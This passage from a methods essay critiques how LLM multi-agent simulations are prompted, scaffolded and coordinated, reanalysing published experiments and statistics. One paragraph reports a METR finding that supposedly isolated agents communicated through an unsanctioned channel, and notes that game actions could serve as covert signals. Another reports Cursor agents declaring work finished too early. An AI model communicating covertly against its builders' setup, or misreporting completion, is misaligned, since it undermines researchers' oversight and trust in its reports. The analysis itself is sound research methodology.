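| Model used as judge | Simulations flagged | Agreement with humans (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.0% | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.5% | 0.47 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 52.0% | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49.1% | 0.54 |
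| Kimi K3 | 45.1% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.9% | 0.24 |

The average of 50.6% is a rough estimate, because the mean κ is only 0.49 and the strictest judge flagged more than twice as many simulations as the most lenient. The two models that agreed best with the human judges flagged 45% and 52%, which gives the average some support. But the comparison with human judges covered only 33 simulations from 20 papers, and those judges were two of the paper's authors, who also developed the principles.

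The estimate could be too high, because the models tended to be stricter than the humans. It could also be too low, because the audit leaves out simulations whose prompts were missing, and researchers who don't publish their prompts may steer more than those who do.

The rates also vary by subject. The judges flagged 79% of games with hidden roles, such as Werewolf, and 75% of studies of persuasion and debate, but only about 42% of studies of cooperation and public goods. The high rate for hidden-role games may be partly due to their rules, since a werewolf player has to hide its role and the prompt can hardly avoid asking for deception. This instruction is a fault in a study of whether agents deceive, but not in a study of how well they do it.

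### Personas as steering

Much of the disagreement between the models and the humans was about personas. The models often flagged personality traits as steering, even though their instructions said that personas such as openness, helpfulness and aggressiveness were acceptable. The humans accepted such traits as a way to represent a varied population.

That exemption is too broad. In the fishery, it would allow "you are aggressive and take what you want", even though that line largely determines how much the agent takes. *The PIMMUR Principles* treats a mostly selfish population as steering when the study is about people in general, so the judges' instructions were looser than the principle they were applying.

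How a trait is distributed across agents matters as much as the trait itself. In the paper's own fake-news simulation, described below, each agent was randomly assigned a positive or negative value for each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). An agent's description may still push it towards a particular response, but the traits don't push the group in a consistent direction. Researchers can also compare agents with and without a trait to measure its effect.

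Random assignment does not produce a realistic population, though. The simulation drew ages evenly between 18 and 64 and assigned each trait by coin toss, whereas real traits vary by degree and some are more common than others. This is adequate for studying whether agreeable agents believe more rumours, but predicting how a particular town would respond requires the town's actual mix of people.

### Removing the line and running the study again

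*The PIMMUR Principles* also repeats five published experiments under its own requirements. Three of these repetitions changed how agents interacted or what they knew about one another. The other two, on fake news and the telephone game, mainly removed a line from the prompt, so they give the clearest evidence of the effect such a line can have.

The fake-news experiment comes from *From Skepticism to Acceptance* (2024), which simulated how false stories spread. In the repetition, 30 GPT-3.5 agents interacted for 20 rounds, and two of them started with a false story. In each round, every agent talked with three others, updated its memory and decided whether it believed the story. The original prompt told agents that humans often exhibit confirmation bias and that they should "demonstrate a similar tendency" by favouring information that fits their existing beliefs.

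With this instruction, an average of 56.1% of the agents believed the story at the end, compared with 32.8% without it. Each condition covered six stories, with three runs per story. In a third condition, agents received the opposite instruction, to favour information that contradicts their beliefs. The results without either instruction were closer to those from this third condition than to those from the first.

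The agents' written reasoning helps explain the change. Agents with the instruction repeated it word for word and endorsed the story, while those without it often asked for independent verification or used what they had learned in training. When the story was about hurricanes at the equator, nearly all the simulations without the instruction reached complete disbelief within five rounds.

The paper reports t(17) = 4.35 and P = 0.011 for the difference, but these are inconsistent, because that t value would give P ≈ 0.0004. The methods section describes an independent-samples t test, which would have 34 degrees of freedom for two groups of 18 runs. If the reported spreads (32.16 and 18.17 percentage points) are standard deviations, that test gives t ≈ 2.68 and P ≈ 0.011, which matches the printed P value. Seventeen degrees of freedom would fit a paired test, so the t and P values probably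 come from different calculations. The difference is significant either way, but with only six stories, its size for other news is uncertain.

The paper's conclusion that the reported convergence of beliefs largely collapsed is a little strong, since a third of the agents still believed the story. Rewording both prompts without changing their meaning also reduced the gap from 23.3 to 16.1 percentage points, so part of the gap depends on incidental wording. The share of believers is not a direct measure of confirmation bias, because an agent that starts out doubting a story and has a strong confirmation bias should go on doubting it. The experiment does show convincingly that the instruction raised belief in false stories, at least for this model. However, the prompt without the instruction was not entirely neutral, because it still told agents that they were simulating a real person in a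 role play.

The telephone game comes from *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (2025). A message passes along a chain of 15 agents, and each agent retells it in its own words. The original prompt included the words "as accurately as possible". The repeat experiment, again using GPT-3.5, ran 100 chains with these words, 100 without them and 100 with a request to be as inaccurate as possible. It measured how similar in meaning each retelling was to the original message.

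Without the request for accuracy, messages lost their meaning significantly faster (β = 0.011, P < 0.0001). If this coefficient is the difference per retelling, it adds up to about 0.16 over the chain, on a scale where identical messages score 1. The paper reports no significant difference between the chains without an instruction and those with the request for inaccuracy (β = 0.044, P = 0.079). But this coefficient is four times as large as the first and much less precise, so a considerable difference could have gone undetected.

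The request for accuracy is a flaw if it pushes agents toward the result the study reports. Repeating it undermines a finding that chains of agents preserve messages well, because the prompt steered them toward doing so. But if the study finds that messages become distorted, the evidence is stronger because the distortion occurred despite the request. Similarly, in the fishery, agents who preserve the stock after the prompt has urged them to catch as much as possible provide better evidence of restraint than agents whose prompt never mentioned the size of the catch.

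## Adding memory, planning and message channels

In a fishing game with ten agents, the goal and rules in the prompt stay the same from month to month. For the agents to remember last month's catches, stick to a plan or agree on a quota, the builder has to give them a memory, somewhere to plan and a way to talk. These components make new behaviour possible, but they can also produce some of the behaviour that a study then credits to the agents.

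### What each component puts into the prompt

| Component | What enters the prompt | When it changes | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window of past turns | The last few observations and actions | Every turn, as the oldest entry drops out | Reacting to recent events, not repeating a failed move |
| Private scratchpad | The agent's own notes | Whenever the agent rewrites them | Keeping a plan or fact after it has left the window |
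| Searchable memory | Stored records that match the present situation | Records accumulate, and the selection changes with each decision | Acting on something that happened long ago |
| Reflection | General conclusions from many records | At intervals, or after enough has happened | Revising an opinion of another agent |
| Planning step | Intended actions, in order | At the start of a period, or when events upset the plan | Pursuing a goal over many turns |
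| Broadcast messages | Text that one agent sends to all | After each turn or round of talk | Agreeing on a target, a time or a rule |
| Private messages | Text that one agent sends to chosen others | After each exchange | Side deals, secrets, telling different agents different things |

In ALEM, the survival game with a warrior, a forager and a miner, Tessera and colleagues' program combines several of these components. At every step, it builds a new prompt from the rules, the last eight observations and actions, teammates' messages, the agent's notes and the current observation. A message can be up to 400 characters long and a note up to 1,000. The model reasons before it chooses an action, but the program does not carry this reasoning to the next step. An agent that has worked out a five-step plan must copy it into its notes or a message, or work it out again.

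The builder also decides whether sending a message uses up an agent's turn. ALEM's agents can send a message along with each action, but in other testbeds a message takes the whole turn. Agents in those testbeds may talk less simply because they have work to do, so less talk is not evidence that they are less inclined to cooperate.

Who receives a message also matters. If a fisher broadcasts a proposed quota, every agent knows the others have received it. With private messages, the fisher can promise restraint to one neighbour and suggest a secret deal to another. The Diplomacy harness allows both public and private messages because secret deals are a large part of that game.

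### Removing components in ALEM

Tessera and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma-4-31B on ALEM's hard setting, removing messages, the scratchpad and reasoning one at a time. Users cannot switch off Gemini's reasoning through Google's interface, so the researchers reduced it to the lowest level available.

| Scaffold | Gemini, coordination reward | Gemini, base reward | Gemma, coordination reward | Gemma, base reward |
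|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 17.5% | 13.8% | 8.8% | 7.3% |
| Without messages | 5.3% | 11.6% | 3.8% | 8.3% |
| Without scratchpad | 13.1% | 13.6% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Reasoning reduced (Gemini) or off (Gemma) | 9.7% | 10.3% | 5.5% | 4.6% |

Removing messages reduced coordination the most. Gemini's coordination reward fell by 70% and Gemma's by 57%, while their base rewards changed less and in opposite directions. This makes sense, since it is hard for agents to arrange synchronous tasks just by watching one another.

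The two models also used the channel differently. Across all difficulty settings, 35.7% of Gemini's messages coordinated timing, compared with 21.7% of Gemma's, and Gemini more often proposed joint targets and assigned actions to teammates. Another model classified the messages, so these shares are approximate. Fewer than 2% of either model's messages contained a question. Because the agents used the channel to make announcements and assign actions, the ablation is evidence that short instructions are useful, but it provides little evidence about discussion or bargaining.

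Removing the scratchpad lowered Gemini's coordination reward from 17.5% to 13.1% but hardly changed Gemma's. This may be because Gemini used it more for planning. About 69% of Gemini's entries contained an ordered plan, compared with 32.5% of Gemma's. One Gemini agent, for example, listed its actions for turns 9 to 12, including completing a handover and giving wood to a teammate it expected to ask for some. Gemma mostly wrote one-line summaries of positions and health, which the next observation would have contained anyway. Gemini's loss is less certain than the loss from removing messages, since the 95% confidence interval for its reward with the full scaffold ran from 13.5% to 21.5%.

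The agents still had the window of eight turns, so this test removed only part of their memory. Neither model used its notes much for remembering. Words about the past, such as "tried" or "failed", appeared in 9.0% of Gemini's entries and 6.7% of Gemma's. A builder who adds a scratchpad so that agents can learn from their mistakes should read the entries to check whether they do.

Reasoning was the only component whose removal lowered both kinds of reward for both models. Its effect is also the hardest to interpret, because removing it changed how the agents used the other components. Gemini's average note shrank from 207 to 69 characters and its average message from 132 to 53, so poorer messages may have caused some of its lost coordination. Gemma's average note grew from 153 to 228 characters and contained far more words such as "will" and "next", which suggests that it moved some of its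 reasoning into its notes, though its scores still fell. Running Gemini with full reasoning but a cap of about 50 characters per message would show how much of its loss came from shorter messages.

A message channel may also help less when the agents using it are different models. Tessera and colleagues tested six mixed teams. All six earned less coordination reward than their members averaged in teams of copies, by a mean of 3.3 percentage points, although five earned more base reward. The researchers suggest that mixed teams may have to align how they communicate and plan. Six teams is a small sample, but a builder who tests a channel only among copies of one model could overestimate how much it would help a mixed team.

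### Chat, a written plan and a coordinator in AgentWorld

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks set in a two-dimensional role-playing game. In each task, 3 to 20 agents with different skills, equipment and starting places have 25 to 55 rounds to finish. In one, miners dig ore and coal, a smelter turns them into iron bars, and smiths forge weapons from the bars. An agent cannot see its teammates' observations or past actions, so it depends on chat to learn their progress. Chat is one of 13 tools, and an agent can use one tool per round.

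The table gives the results with Gemini 3 Flash.

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Random legal actions, no language model | 5.7% |
| Team without chat, with a shared plan written by people | 17.6% |
| Team without chat | 22.9% |
| One agent with all the roles and items | 28.6% |
| Default team, with chat | 52.0% |
| Team in which one agent sees all messages and coordinates | 60.0% |

Teams with chat solved more than twice as many tasks as teams without it. A plan written in advance by people did not make up for the lack of chat. Shu and colleagues explain that agents without chat cannot check on their teammates or fix a plan when its assumptions fail, so they get stuck at steps that depend on somebody else. The students who waited for their professor to announce the homework got stuck in much the same way. Agents without a plan, by contrast, just act on what they observe.

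I would not conclude that the plan did harm, though, because the difference may be only about two tasks. Most of the control results match fractions of 35 tasks (22.9% is 8 of 35, and 60.0% is 21 of 35), the size of a subset Shu and colleagues used for several other tests. The result with the plan matches 6 of 34. The coordinator's advantage may be just as small, because the default team solved 19 of the 35 tasks in that subset (54.3%). The gap between 19 and 8 is much better evidence that chat helped.

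Adding a team with both the plan and chat would show whether agents benefit from a plan they can revise. The coordinator condition also needs another control, because one agent both saw all the messages and directed the team, and either could explain any gain.

Sending more messages was not associated with solving more tasks. GPT-5 Mini sent 44.1 messages per task and solved 36% of the tasks, while Gemini sent 11.0 and solved 52%. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot show that messaging caused the failures, but GPT-5 Mini did spend 26% of its actions on chat in the tasks it failed.

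Some apparent communication problems came from poor record-keeping. Shu and colleagues sorted the errors in Gemini's messages into six types, and the largest, at 37.7%, was stale or redundant messages. In one case, an agent asked whether the sticks were ready after the wizard had used them to make the staff. Adding a list of completed steps to every prompt might prevent such messages better than a wider message channel would.

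### Rescue teams that did as well without messages

In *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents*, Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues (2025) got a very different result. In their system, VirT-Lab, agents running on GPT-4o-mini have 2,000 steps to search a building for 35 victims and carry them one at a time to a hospital. The researchers disabled one component at a time and ran each version three times on their easiest map.

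| Version | Victims rescued | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 35 | 731 |
| Without messages | 35 | 718 |
| Without memory | 35 | 1,062 |
| Without the event scheduler | 20.67 | Over 2,000 |
| Without navigation help | 14 | Over 2,000 |

Removing messages did no harm, but the 12-step improvement is well within the variation between runs (standard deviations of 35 to 45 steps). Almutairi and colleagues suggest that the agents saved the time they would have spent talking, and that communication was not critical in such a simple search.

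The agents probably had little need to communicate. The full system's result is identical to that of a five-agent team in another of the paper's tests, where every agent was a transporter and every victim was stable. If the ablation used the same team, no agent needed another's help, and messages could do little more than stop two agents from searching the same room. In ALEM and AgentWorld, by contrast, an agent often cannot finish a job until a teammate acts.

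VirT-Lab could test this explanation, because it also simulates an exercise, from a study of human teams, in which an engineer clears blocked paths and a medic must stabilise critical victims before a transporter moves them. Removing messages from that exercise would probably hurt performance more. Until someone tests this, the result shows only that identical agents with separable work can manage without a message channel.

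Memory made a clear difference in VirT-Lab, which stores an agent's memories in a database and retrieves the ones that match its situation. Without this database, the team still rescued everyone but took 45% longer, which Almutairi and colleagues attribute to agents exploring the same areas again. This test removed much more than ALEM's, in which agents lost only their notes, so the two results don't conflict, and neither measures the value of memory in general.

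### What the agents did and what the software did

The largest losses in the rescue task came from removing two pieces of ordinary software, the event scheduler and the navigation module. The scheduler lets several agents act at the same time instead of in turn. The navigation module works out a route to the agent's destination and adds it to the prompt. Without the module, the agent sees only the adjacent rooms.

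Much of the scheduler's effect may be a matter of time. Suppose that there were five agents, that they rescued victims at a steady pace, and that only one could advance per step without the scheduler. Work that took 731 steps in parallel would then take about 3,650 steps in sequence, and by the time limit the team would have rescued about

35 × 2,000 / (5 × 731) ≈ 19

victims. The observed figure was 20.67. On this reading, the agents decided about as well as before and ran out of time, so the loss is not evidence that the scheduler made them better at coordinating.

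Navigation is different because a reader might credit the agents with finding their way through a building. With the navigation module, code found the route, and the model chose where to go and whether to follow the suggested route. Without it, the team explored only 38.6% of the building and rescued 14 victims in each of the three runs. Anyone who claims that these agents can search a building should therefore mention that they had a route planner.

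The losses can't be used to divide the credit among components. Removing the scheduler reduced the number of victims rescued by 14.33, and removing navigation reduced it by 21. These add up to 35.33, more than the 35 victims in the building. Several components can each be necessary for the same rescue, so an ablation doesn't show what share of the success a component supplied.

A researcher can find out what the model contributes by keeping the software and replacing the model with a simple rule, such as carrying any victim found to the hospital and otherwise going to the nearest unsearched room. If the rule also rescued 35 victims in about 731 steps, the study would offer little evidence of intelligent teamwork. AgentWorld includes a weak version of this test. Its tools automate a lot. For example, a single call to attack a monster covers finding it, fighting it and collecting what it drops.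 Yet random actions with the same tools solved only 5.7% of the tasks, so the choice of actions clearly mattered.

The agents in AgentWorld also had written guides with recipes, monsters' attributes and resource locations. Without the guides, success on the 35-task subset fell from 54.3% to 29.4%. Like the cues in ALEM, the guides make the default score a measure of collaboration rather than discovery, as Shu and colleagues intended.

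Shu and colleagues also try to measure the agents' contribution directly. Starting from the action that completed a task, a language model works backwards and marks each earlier action that helped to make it possible. Their measure, causal collaboration effectiveness, is

CCE = contributing actions / all actions

The paper concludes from Gemini's average of 0.320 that less than a third of its actions contributed to success. But every failed task counts as zero, whatever the agents did in it. On the tasks Gemini solved, the average was 0.609, so most of its actions there contributed. The measure also counts each tool call as one action, so it doesn't show how much of the work the tool did.

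### A channel can change which model looks stronger

A message channel can also affect a comparison between models. Duffy and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 each play France in Diplomacy against six copies of a small model, with and without negotiation messages. Models earned points for survival, supply centres and early victory. o3 led by 3.1 points without messages (P = 0.021) but by only 0.65 points with them (P = 0.79).

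The researchers had noticed that o3 stayed on good terms with the other powers even as its army grew, and they suspected that good relations make a player reluctant to take territory from its allies. This would explain why o3 gained more from playing without messages. But its opponents also lost their messages, so o3 may instead have benefited from a change in how the opponents played.

A researcher who ran only the silent version would report that o3 was clearly stronger, and one who ran only the version with messages would report a near tie. The change is less certain than these results suggest. The difference between the two leads, estimated from the P values, is about 2.5 points with a standard error of about 2.7, so the data are compatible with a lead of the same size in both versions. More games could settle this. Until then, researchers should not assume that a ranking from one version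 holds in the other, and should use silent games for claims about tactical skill and games with messages for claims about diplomacy as a whole.

### Choosing components by the behaviour under study

A scaffold should include a component if the behaviour under study requires it, but not if the component would carry out that behaviour for the agents. In a study of whether agents keep promises, they need a channel to make promises and memory to store them, but the program shouldn't remind them of a promise just before they act. Agents who are supposed to divide work among themselves need to exchange messages, but they shouldn't receive a shared plan that assigns the jobs. A route planner does no harm in a study of how agents decide who searches which wing of a building, but it would spoil a study of how they find their way.

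Under this rule, the scaffold for the fishery depends on the research question. Agents need a record of past catches in nearly every version, since they can't respond to overfishing they don't know about. They need a message channel if the study is about agreements. If it is about restraint without agreement, the builder should leave the channel out and let the agents see only one another's catches. A reflection step can have agents review what happened, but prompting them to consider how the group could do better gives them advice.

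Leaving out a message channel does not guarantee that agents act independently. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, which evaluates AI systems, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages through an unsanctioned channel. A builder whose claim depends on agents not communicating should log everything that one agent can write and another can read, including shared files and the game's own actions. In ALEM, for example, an agent can request wood through an ordinary move, and its teammates see the request for ten turns. Agents could use such requests as signals even if the builder had removed messaging.

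## Setting turn order, division of work and authority

Agents that can remember and exchange messages still need a coordination protocol. The protocol affects behaviour largely by determining what information each agent has when it chooses.

Suppose four agents have to write a plan for saving a lake's fish. Between them, they have to estimate the stock, propose quotas, design the enforcement and work out the cost.

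| Protocol | What an agent sees before it acts | Who chooses the roles | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous action | The task and earlier rounds, but not what the others are doing now | The builder or each agent | Two agents propose quotas and nobody works out the cost |
| Fixed order, free roles | The finished work of every earlier agent | Each agent, on its turn | An early mistake about the stock carries through the plan |
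| Central planner | The planner sees the whole task, the others see their assignments | The planner | A bad division of the work binds everyone |
| Full autonomy | Whatever shared record the agents have, which may be out of date | Each agent | Agents duplicate easy jobs and avoid hard ones |

These protocols can overlap, because simultaneous action is about timing and full autonomy is about authority. They also differ in speed. A fixed order takes four model calls, one after another, while a central planner takes five, but the last four can run in parallel.

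### When all the agents reach at once

The dining-philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965, shows how simultaneous action can fail. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left forks at the same moment, they deadlock, each holding one fork and waiting for a neighbour who is also waiting.

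Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, gave this problem to language-model agents. At each step, a philosopher can grab the left or right fork, release its forks or wait. It sees only its own state and whether the two adjacent forks are free. The default prompt explains the rules and asks the agents to avoid deadlock, maximise the group's meals and share them fairly. The table gives the share of runs that ended in deadlock with five philosophers and no messages between them.

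| Agents | Acting simultaneously | Acting in turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random actions | 13% | 0% |

When acting simultaneously, all five models deadlocked more often than agents that chose at random, though with only 20 runs GPT-5.2's rate is too uncertain to establish a difference. Copies of one model with the same prompt and view tend to reason alike, so they are more likely than random agents to all do the same thing. In one run with three philosophers, each GPT-5.2 agent decided that a consistent order would help and reached for its right fork, causing a deadlock.

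Philosophers who act in turn can still deadlock if each takes its left fork. But the last philosopher can see that its right fork is taken, and can avoid the deadlock by leaving its left fork on the table.

The zeros may make turn-taking look better than it is. Random agents ate 0.303 meals per step when acting simultaneously and 0.048 when taking turns, which suggests that only one philosopher acts per step under turn-taking. With a limit of 30 steps, each philosopher would then act about six times instead of 30 and have fewer chances to get stuck.

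Claude failed in a different way. Its agents spent about 36% of their actions waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini's, and some runs ended without a single meal. No agents were stuck in a circle, each holding a fork the next one needed, but Hasan and BusiReddyGari also count a run as deadlocked if it makes no progress.

### What broke the deadlock

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then kept Gemini's philosophers acting simultaneously and changed one thing at a time.

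| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.146 |
| Memory of three steps | 85% | 0.146 |
| Memory of five steps | 90% | 0.272 |
| One round of messages | 87% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages before acting | 0% | 0.557 |
| Five rounds of messages before acting | 5% | 0.532 |
| Advice to predict the neighbours' moves | 5% | 0.585 |
| Advice to wait now and then | 0% | 0.275 |
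| A rule for which fork to take first | 0% | 0.733 |

Memory made no detectable difference, although a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed with 20 runs per condition. It probably did little because five agents in the same position accumulate similar memories, which give none of them a reason to act differently from the others.

A single round of messages has a similar weakness, because each philosopher announces its plan before reading the others', and its neighbours receive the message one step late. With three rounds, the agents can revise their plans before anyone touches a fork, but each run took four to five times as many model calls. The result of 0% in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.

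The rule about forks worked best but reveals the least about the agents, because they were executing an algorithm that the experimenters had written. It tells even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones to take the left fork first. With this rule, all 20 runs produced the same number of meals per step and the same fairness score, the lowest of any Gemini condition.

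In the February 2026 version of their paper, Hasan and BusiReddyGari blamed the deadlocks on fundamental limitations in how language models coordinate. In a later version, they call the failure "a property of the protocol around the model". The second explanation fits the table above better, but it leaves out the models' contribution. Under the same protocol and prompt, deadlock ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the model.

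Deadlock also became less common when the group grew from five philosophers to ten, with Gemini's rate falling from 90% to 10% and the random agents' rate from 13% to zero. A builder who wants to demonstrate deadlock can therefore get more of it by using fewer agents, and should run random agents to learn how much of it comes from the environment itself.

### Fixed order with free roles

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compares protocols on written tasks such as planning a company's move to a new security system. Dochkina describes more than 25,000 task runs with eight models, 4 to 256 agents and eight protocols, but the breakdown by series adds up to 20,810. The table shows the quality scores for four of the protocols, and a later paper is to give the results for the other four.

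| Protocol | What an agent sees | 8 GPT-4.1-mini agents | 16 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, free roles | Finished work of earlier agents | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Central planner | The role the planner assigned | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Announced intentions | The roles others say they intend to take | 0.510 | Not reported |
| Full autonomy | Roles that agents took in earlier tasks | 0.503 | Not reported |

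Dochkina's two headline results come from different models and baselines. Fixed order beat full autonomy by 44% in the pilot with GPT-4.1-mini, and it beat the central planner by 14% with Claude. Its advantage over the planner was about 12% with both DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

Dochkina concludes that the best protocol lies between control and autonomy. But in the "full autonomy" condition, the agents choose their roles at the same time and can consult only a history of earlier tasks. Like the philosophers, they can't see what the others are choosing, so several may take the same role. Agents that could watch one another work would have just as much autonomy and much better information. The 44% gap may therefore be due more to whether agents can see finished work than to how much autonomy they have, and Dochkina's own explanation also relies on what each agent sees. Having agents announce their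 intentions once barely helped here either.

The scores come from a language model that was not part of the team. It rated accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use from 1 to 4, and the quality score is

Q = (accuracy + completeness + coherence + readiness) / 16

so the lowest possible score is 0.25. Dochkina acknowledges that such judges may prefer long answers. That could favour a fixed order, in which each agent can add to what the others have written.

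The study doesn't establish that the tasks needed several agents. Dochkina generated them artificially and reports no comparison with a single agent. Quality stayed at about 0.96 as teams of GPT-4.1-mini agents grew from 64 to 256, so the extra agents did no harm to quality, but there is no sign that they helped. This test used the simplest tasks, scores were already near the maximum, and about 45% of the agents in the largest team did nothing.

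The claim that weaker models do better under rigid structure has little support. In a separate test with eight agents, free choice of roles raised Claude's score from 0.574 to 0.594 and lowered GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519. But GLM-5 is the only example of a weak model in that comparison, and both GLM-5 and GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, did better with free roles in a fixed order than under a central planner.

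### Whether the task needs a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) includes the comparison that Dochkina's study lacks. It tested a single agent and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, with the same tools and a matched computing budget. On financial analysis, the single agent averaged 34.9%, a team with a central planner 63.1%, and a team without one 60.9%. On this benchmark, having a team mattered far more than whether the team had a planner.

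Every kind of team did worse than the single agent on Minecraft crafting tasks. The single agent scored 56.8%, the centrally planned team 28.2%, and agents working independently 17.0%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three turns. The centrally planned team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory.

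Automated design doesn't solve this problem. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, tested teams whose structure a program had generated. These teams consistently did worse than a single model that answered each question several times and kept the most common answer, and they cost up to ten times as much.

### Assigning the work in advance

If a task does suit a team, the builder can assign the parts or let the agents claim them. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, compared the two with teams of up to five agents on coding projects of 20 subtasks each. They took their upper limit from Amdahl's law, which gives the greatest possible speedup with s workers when a share p of the work can run in parallel:

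S = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Five agents can work at most about 3.6 times as fast as one if 90% of the work can run in parallel, and 1.2 times as fast if 20% can.

Teams with assigned subtasks had a median speedup of 1.36 over one agent working alone. Teams that claimed their own subtasks had a median of 0.88, so they were typically slower than a single agent. They also failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned subtasks. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote finished work and started subtasks before the code they depended on existed. The pattern held for all three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2.

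Free claiming had one advantage. When an agent was slow, others could take over the remaining work, so the typical gap between the slowest agent and the average was 1.42 seconds instead of 2.64.

Mieczkowski and colleagues call the teams with assigned work centralised, but the experimenters, not an agent, divided the work. The comparison therefore shows how much a good division of labour helps. A planner agent would probably help less, because it could divide the work badly.

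Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, varied the amount of central control gradually, with five agents on one model. At a setting of d = 0, a central controller handles the whole request. At d = 1, the agents decide among themselves whether to do the work, split it or pass it on. For values in between, a coordinator splits the request and sends each piece at random to one of the two systems. The probability that a piece goes to the decentralised system is

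q = 2d for 0 < d ≤ 0.5, and q = 2d − 1 for 0.5 < d < 1

with smaller pieces in the lower range. An intermediate setting had the highest average accuracy in five of six cases, but no setting was best throughout. Intermediate settings also had more chances to come first, since Peng and colleagues tested 13 of them and only two endpoints.

Splitting the request may explain much of the gain. On BBH, a set of reasoning problems, accuracy rose from 21.7% at d = 0 to 75.0% at d = 0.0001. At d = 0.0001, each piece of the request has only a 0.02% chance of leaving the central system, so authority was almost as centralized as before. But the coordinator now split the request and combined the answers. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of splitting.

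### How Cursor arrived at planners and workers

Engineers often settle on a protocol by trial and error. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), Lin describes how Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, ran hundreds of agents on a single project. The main test was to build a web browser from scratch.

In Cursor's first design, all agents had equal status. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file, using a lock so that only one agent could edit it at a time. Some agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Cursor then dropped the locks and rejected an update only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This removed much of the waiting, but the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard parts of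 the browser.

Cursor therefore separated planning from execution. The longer follow-up, Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes several versions. One had a planner, an executor, workers and a judge, but the slowest worker delayed the rest. Another gave a single agent so many duties that it stopped delegating and declared the work finished too early. In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can hand part of the goal to a subplanner, which can do the same. Each worker sees only its own task, works on its own copy of the code and reports to the planner that requested the task.

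Cursor also removed an integrator, an agent that checked and merged all the work. It became a bottleneck with hundreds of workers, and the workers could resolve most conflicts themselves. Cursor accepted a small, steady rate of errors because requiring perfect code before every commit had nearly halted the system.

This is a vendor's description of its own product, and it contains no controlled comparisons. Cursor changed models, prompts and project instructions along with the protocol, and Lin considers the prompts more important than the harness or the models. The account is better evidence of how the flat design failed than of how much the planners improved the result. The failures resemble those that Mieczkowski and colleagues measured when agents claimed their own subtasks.

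### Whether stronger models need less structure

Part of Cursor's experience suggests that more capable agents need fewer separate roles. The company dropped the judge once agents followed instructions reliably, and dropped the integrator because workers could manage without it. Both roles had compensated for individual agents' mistakes, which more capable agents make less often.

Greater capability helps less when agents have to choose without seeing one another's choices. A philosopher may understand deadlock and still not know which fork its neighbour will take. Stronger models could get around this by using a difference between them, such as their seat numbers, and trusting the others to use the same one. Gemini came close to doing this when the prompt told it to predict its neighbours' moves. But Cursor's agents and the three models in the coding study, all from 2025 or early 2026, still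 interfered with one another when nobody had assigned the work.

Stronger models may also reduce the need for a team. Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a task's problems. This threshold is rough because their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results.

### Better output and better evidence

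A protocol can improve a team's output by fixing in advance a decision that a researcher wanted to watch the agents make. Cursor's engineers created the planners and workers and told each what to do. Lin remarks that the final design resembles human software teams and that, since nobody trained the models to work this way, "it's emergent behavior". The engineers found that this arrangement worked better for them than the others they tried, which is useful to know but doesn't show that agents organise themselves into teams.

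Dochkina's agents more plausibly divided the work themselves, because nobody assigned their roles. Eight agents used 5,006 different role names across the tasks, which Dochkina treats as evidence that they invented new specialisms. But agents can give the same work many names, so a researcher would have to check whether their contributions also differed. The fixed order also helps produce the division, since an agent that has just read a finished cost estimate has a reason to do something else.

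The protocol affects how to interpret restraint in the fishery. If ten agents fish simultaneously, each has to hold back without knowing whether the others will. If they fish in a fixed order, the first can take the most and the last sees exactly what remains, so the builder should shuffle the order every month to avoid mistaking the advantage of an early turn for greed. If a planner sets every catch, the lake may do best, but researchers then observe one agent's judgement and whether the other nine obey.

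## Checking whether the agents recognise the experiment

Suppose a builder removes every persona and piece of advice from the fishery prompt, leaving only the rules: ten agents, one lake, and fish that double each month. Many textbooks describe this situation as a tragedy of the commons. A model that recognises it may recall that such lakes tend to collapse, or that some communities saved theirs by agreeing on quotas, and act accordingly. Even a sparse, neutral prompt can therefore determine the outcome.

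Experiment recognition is a model's ability to tell from the prompt which known experiment it is in or what the study is testing. It hardly matters to an engineer who only needs the agents to preserve the lake, but it matters a great deal in a simulation of villagers who don't know the experiment, or in a study of what agents do in situations nobody has written about.

### A few rounds of the naming game

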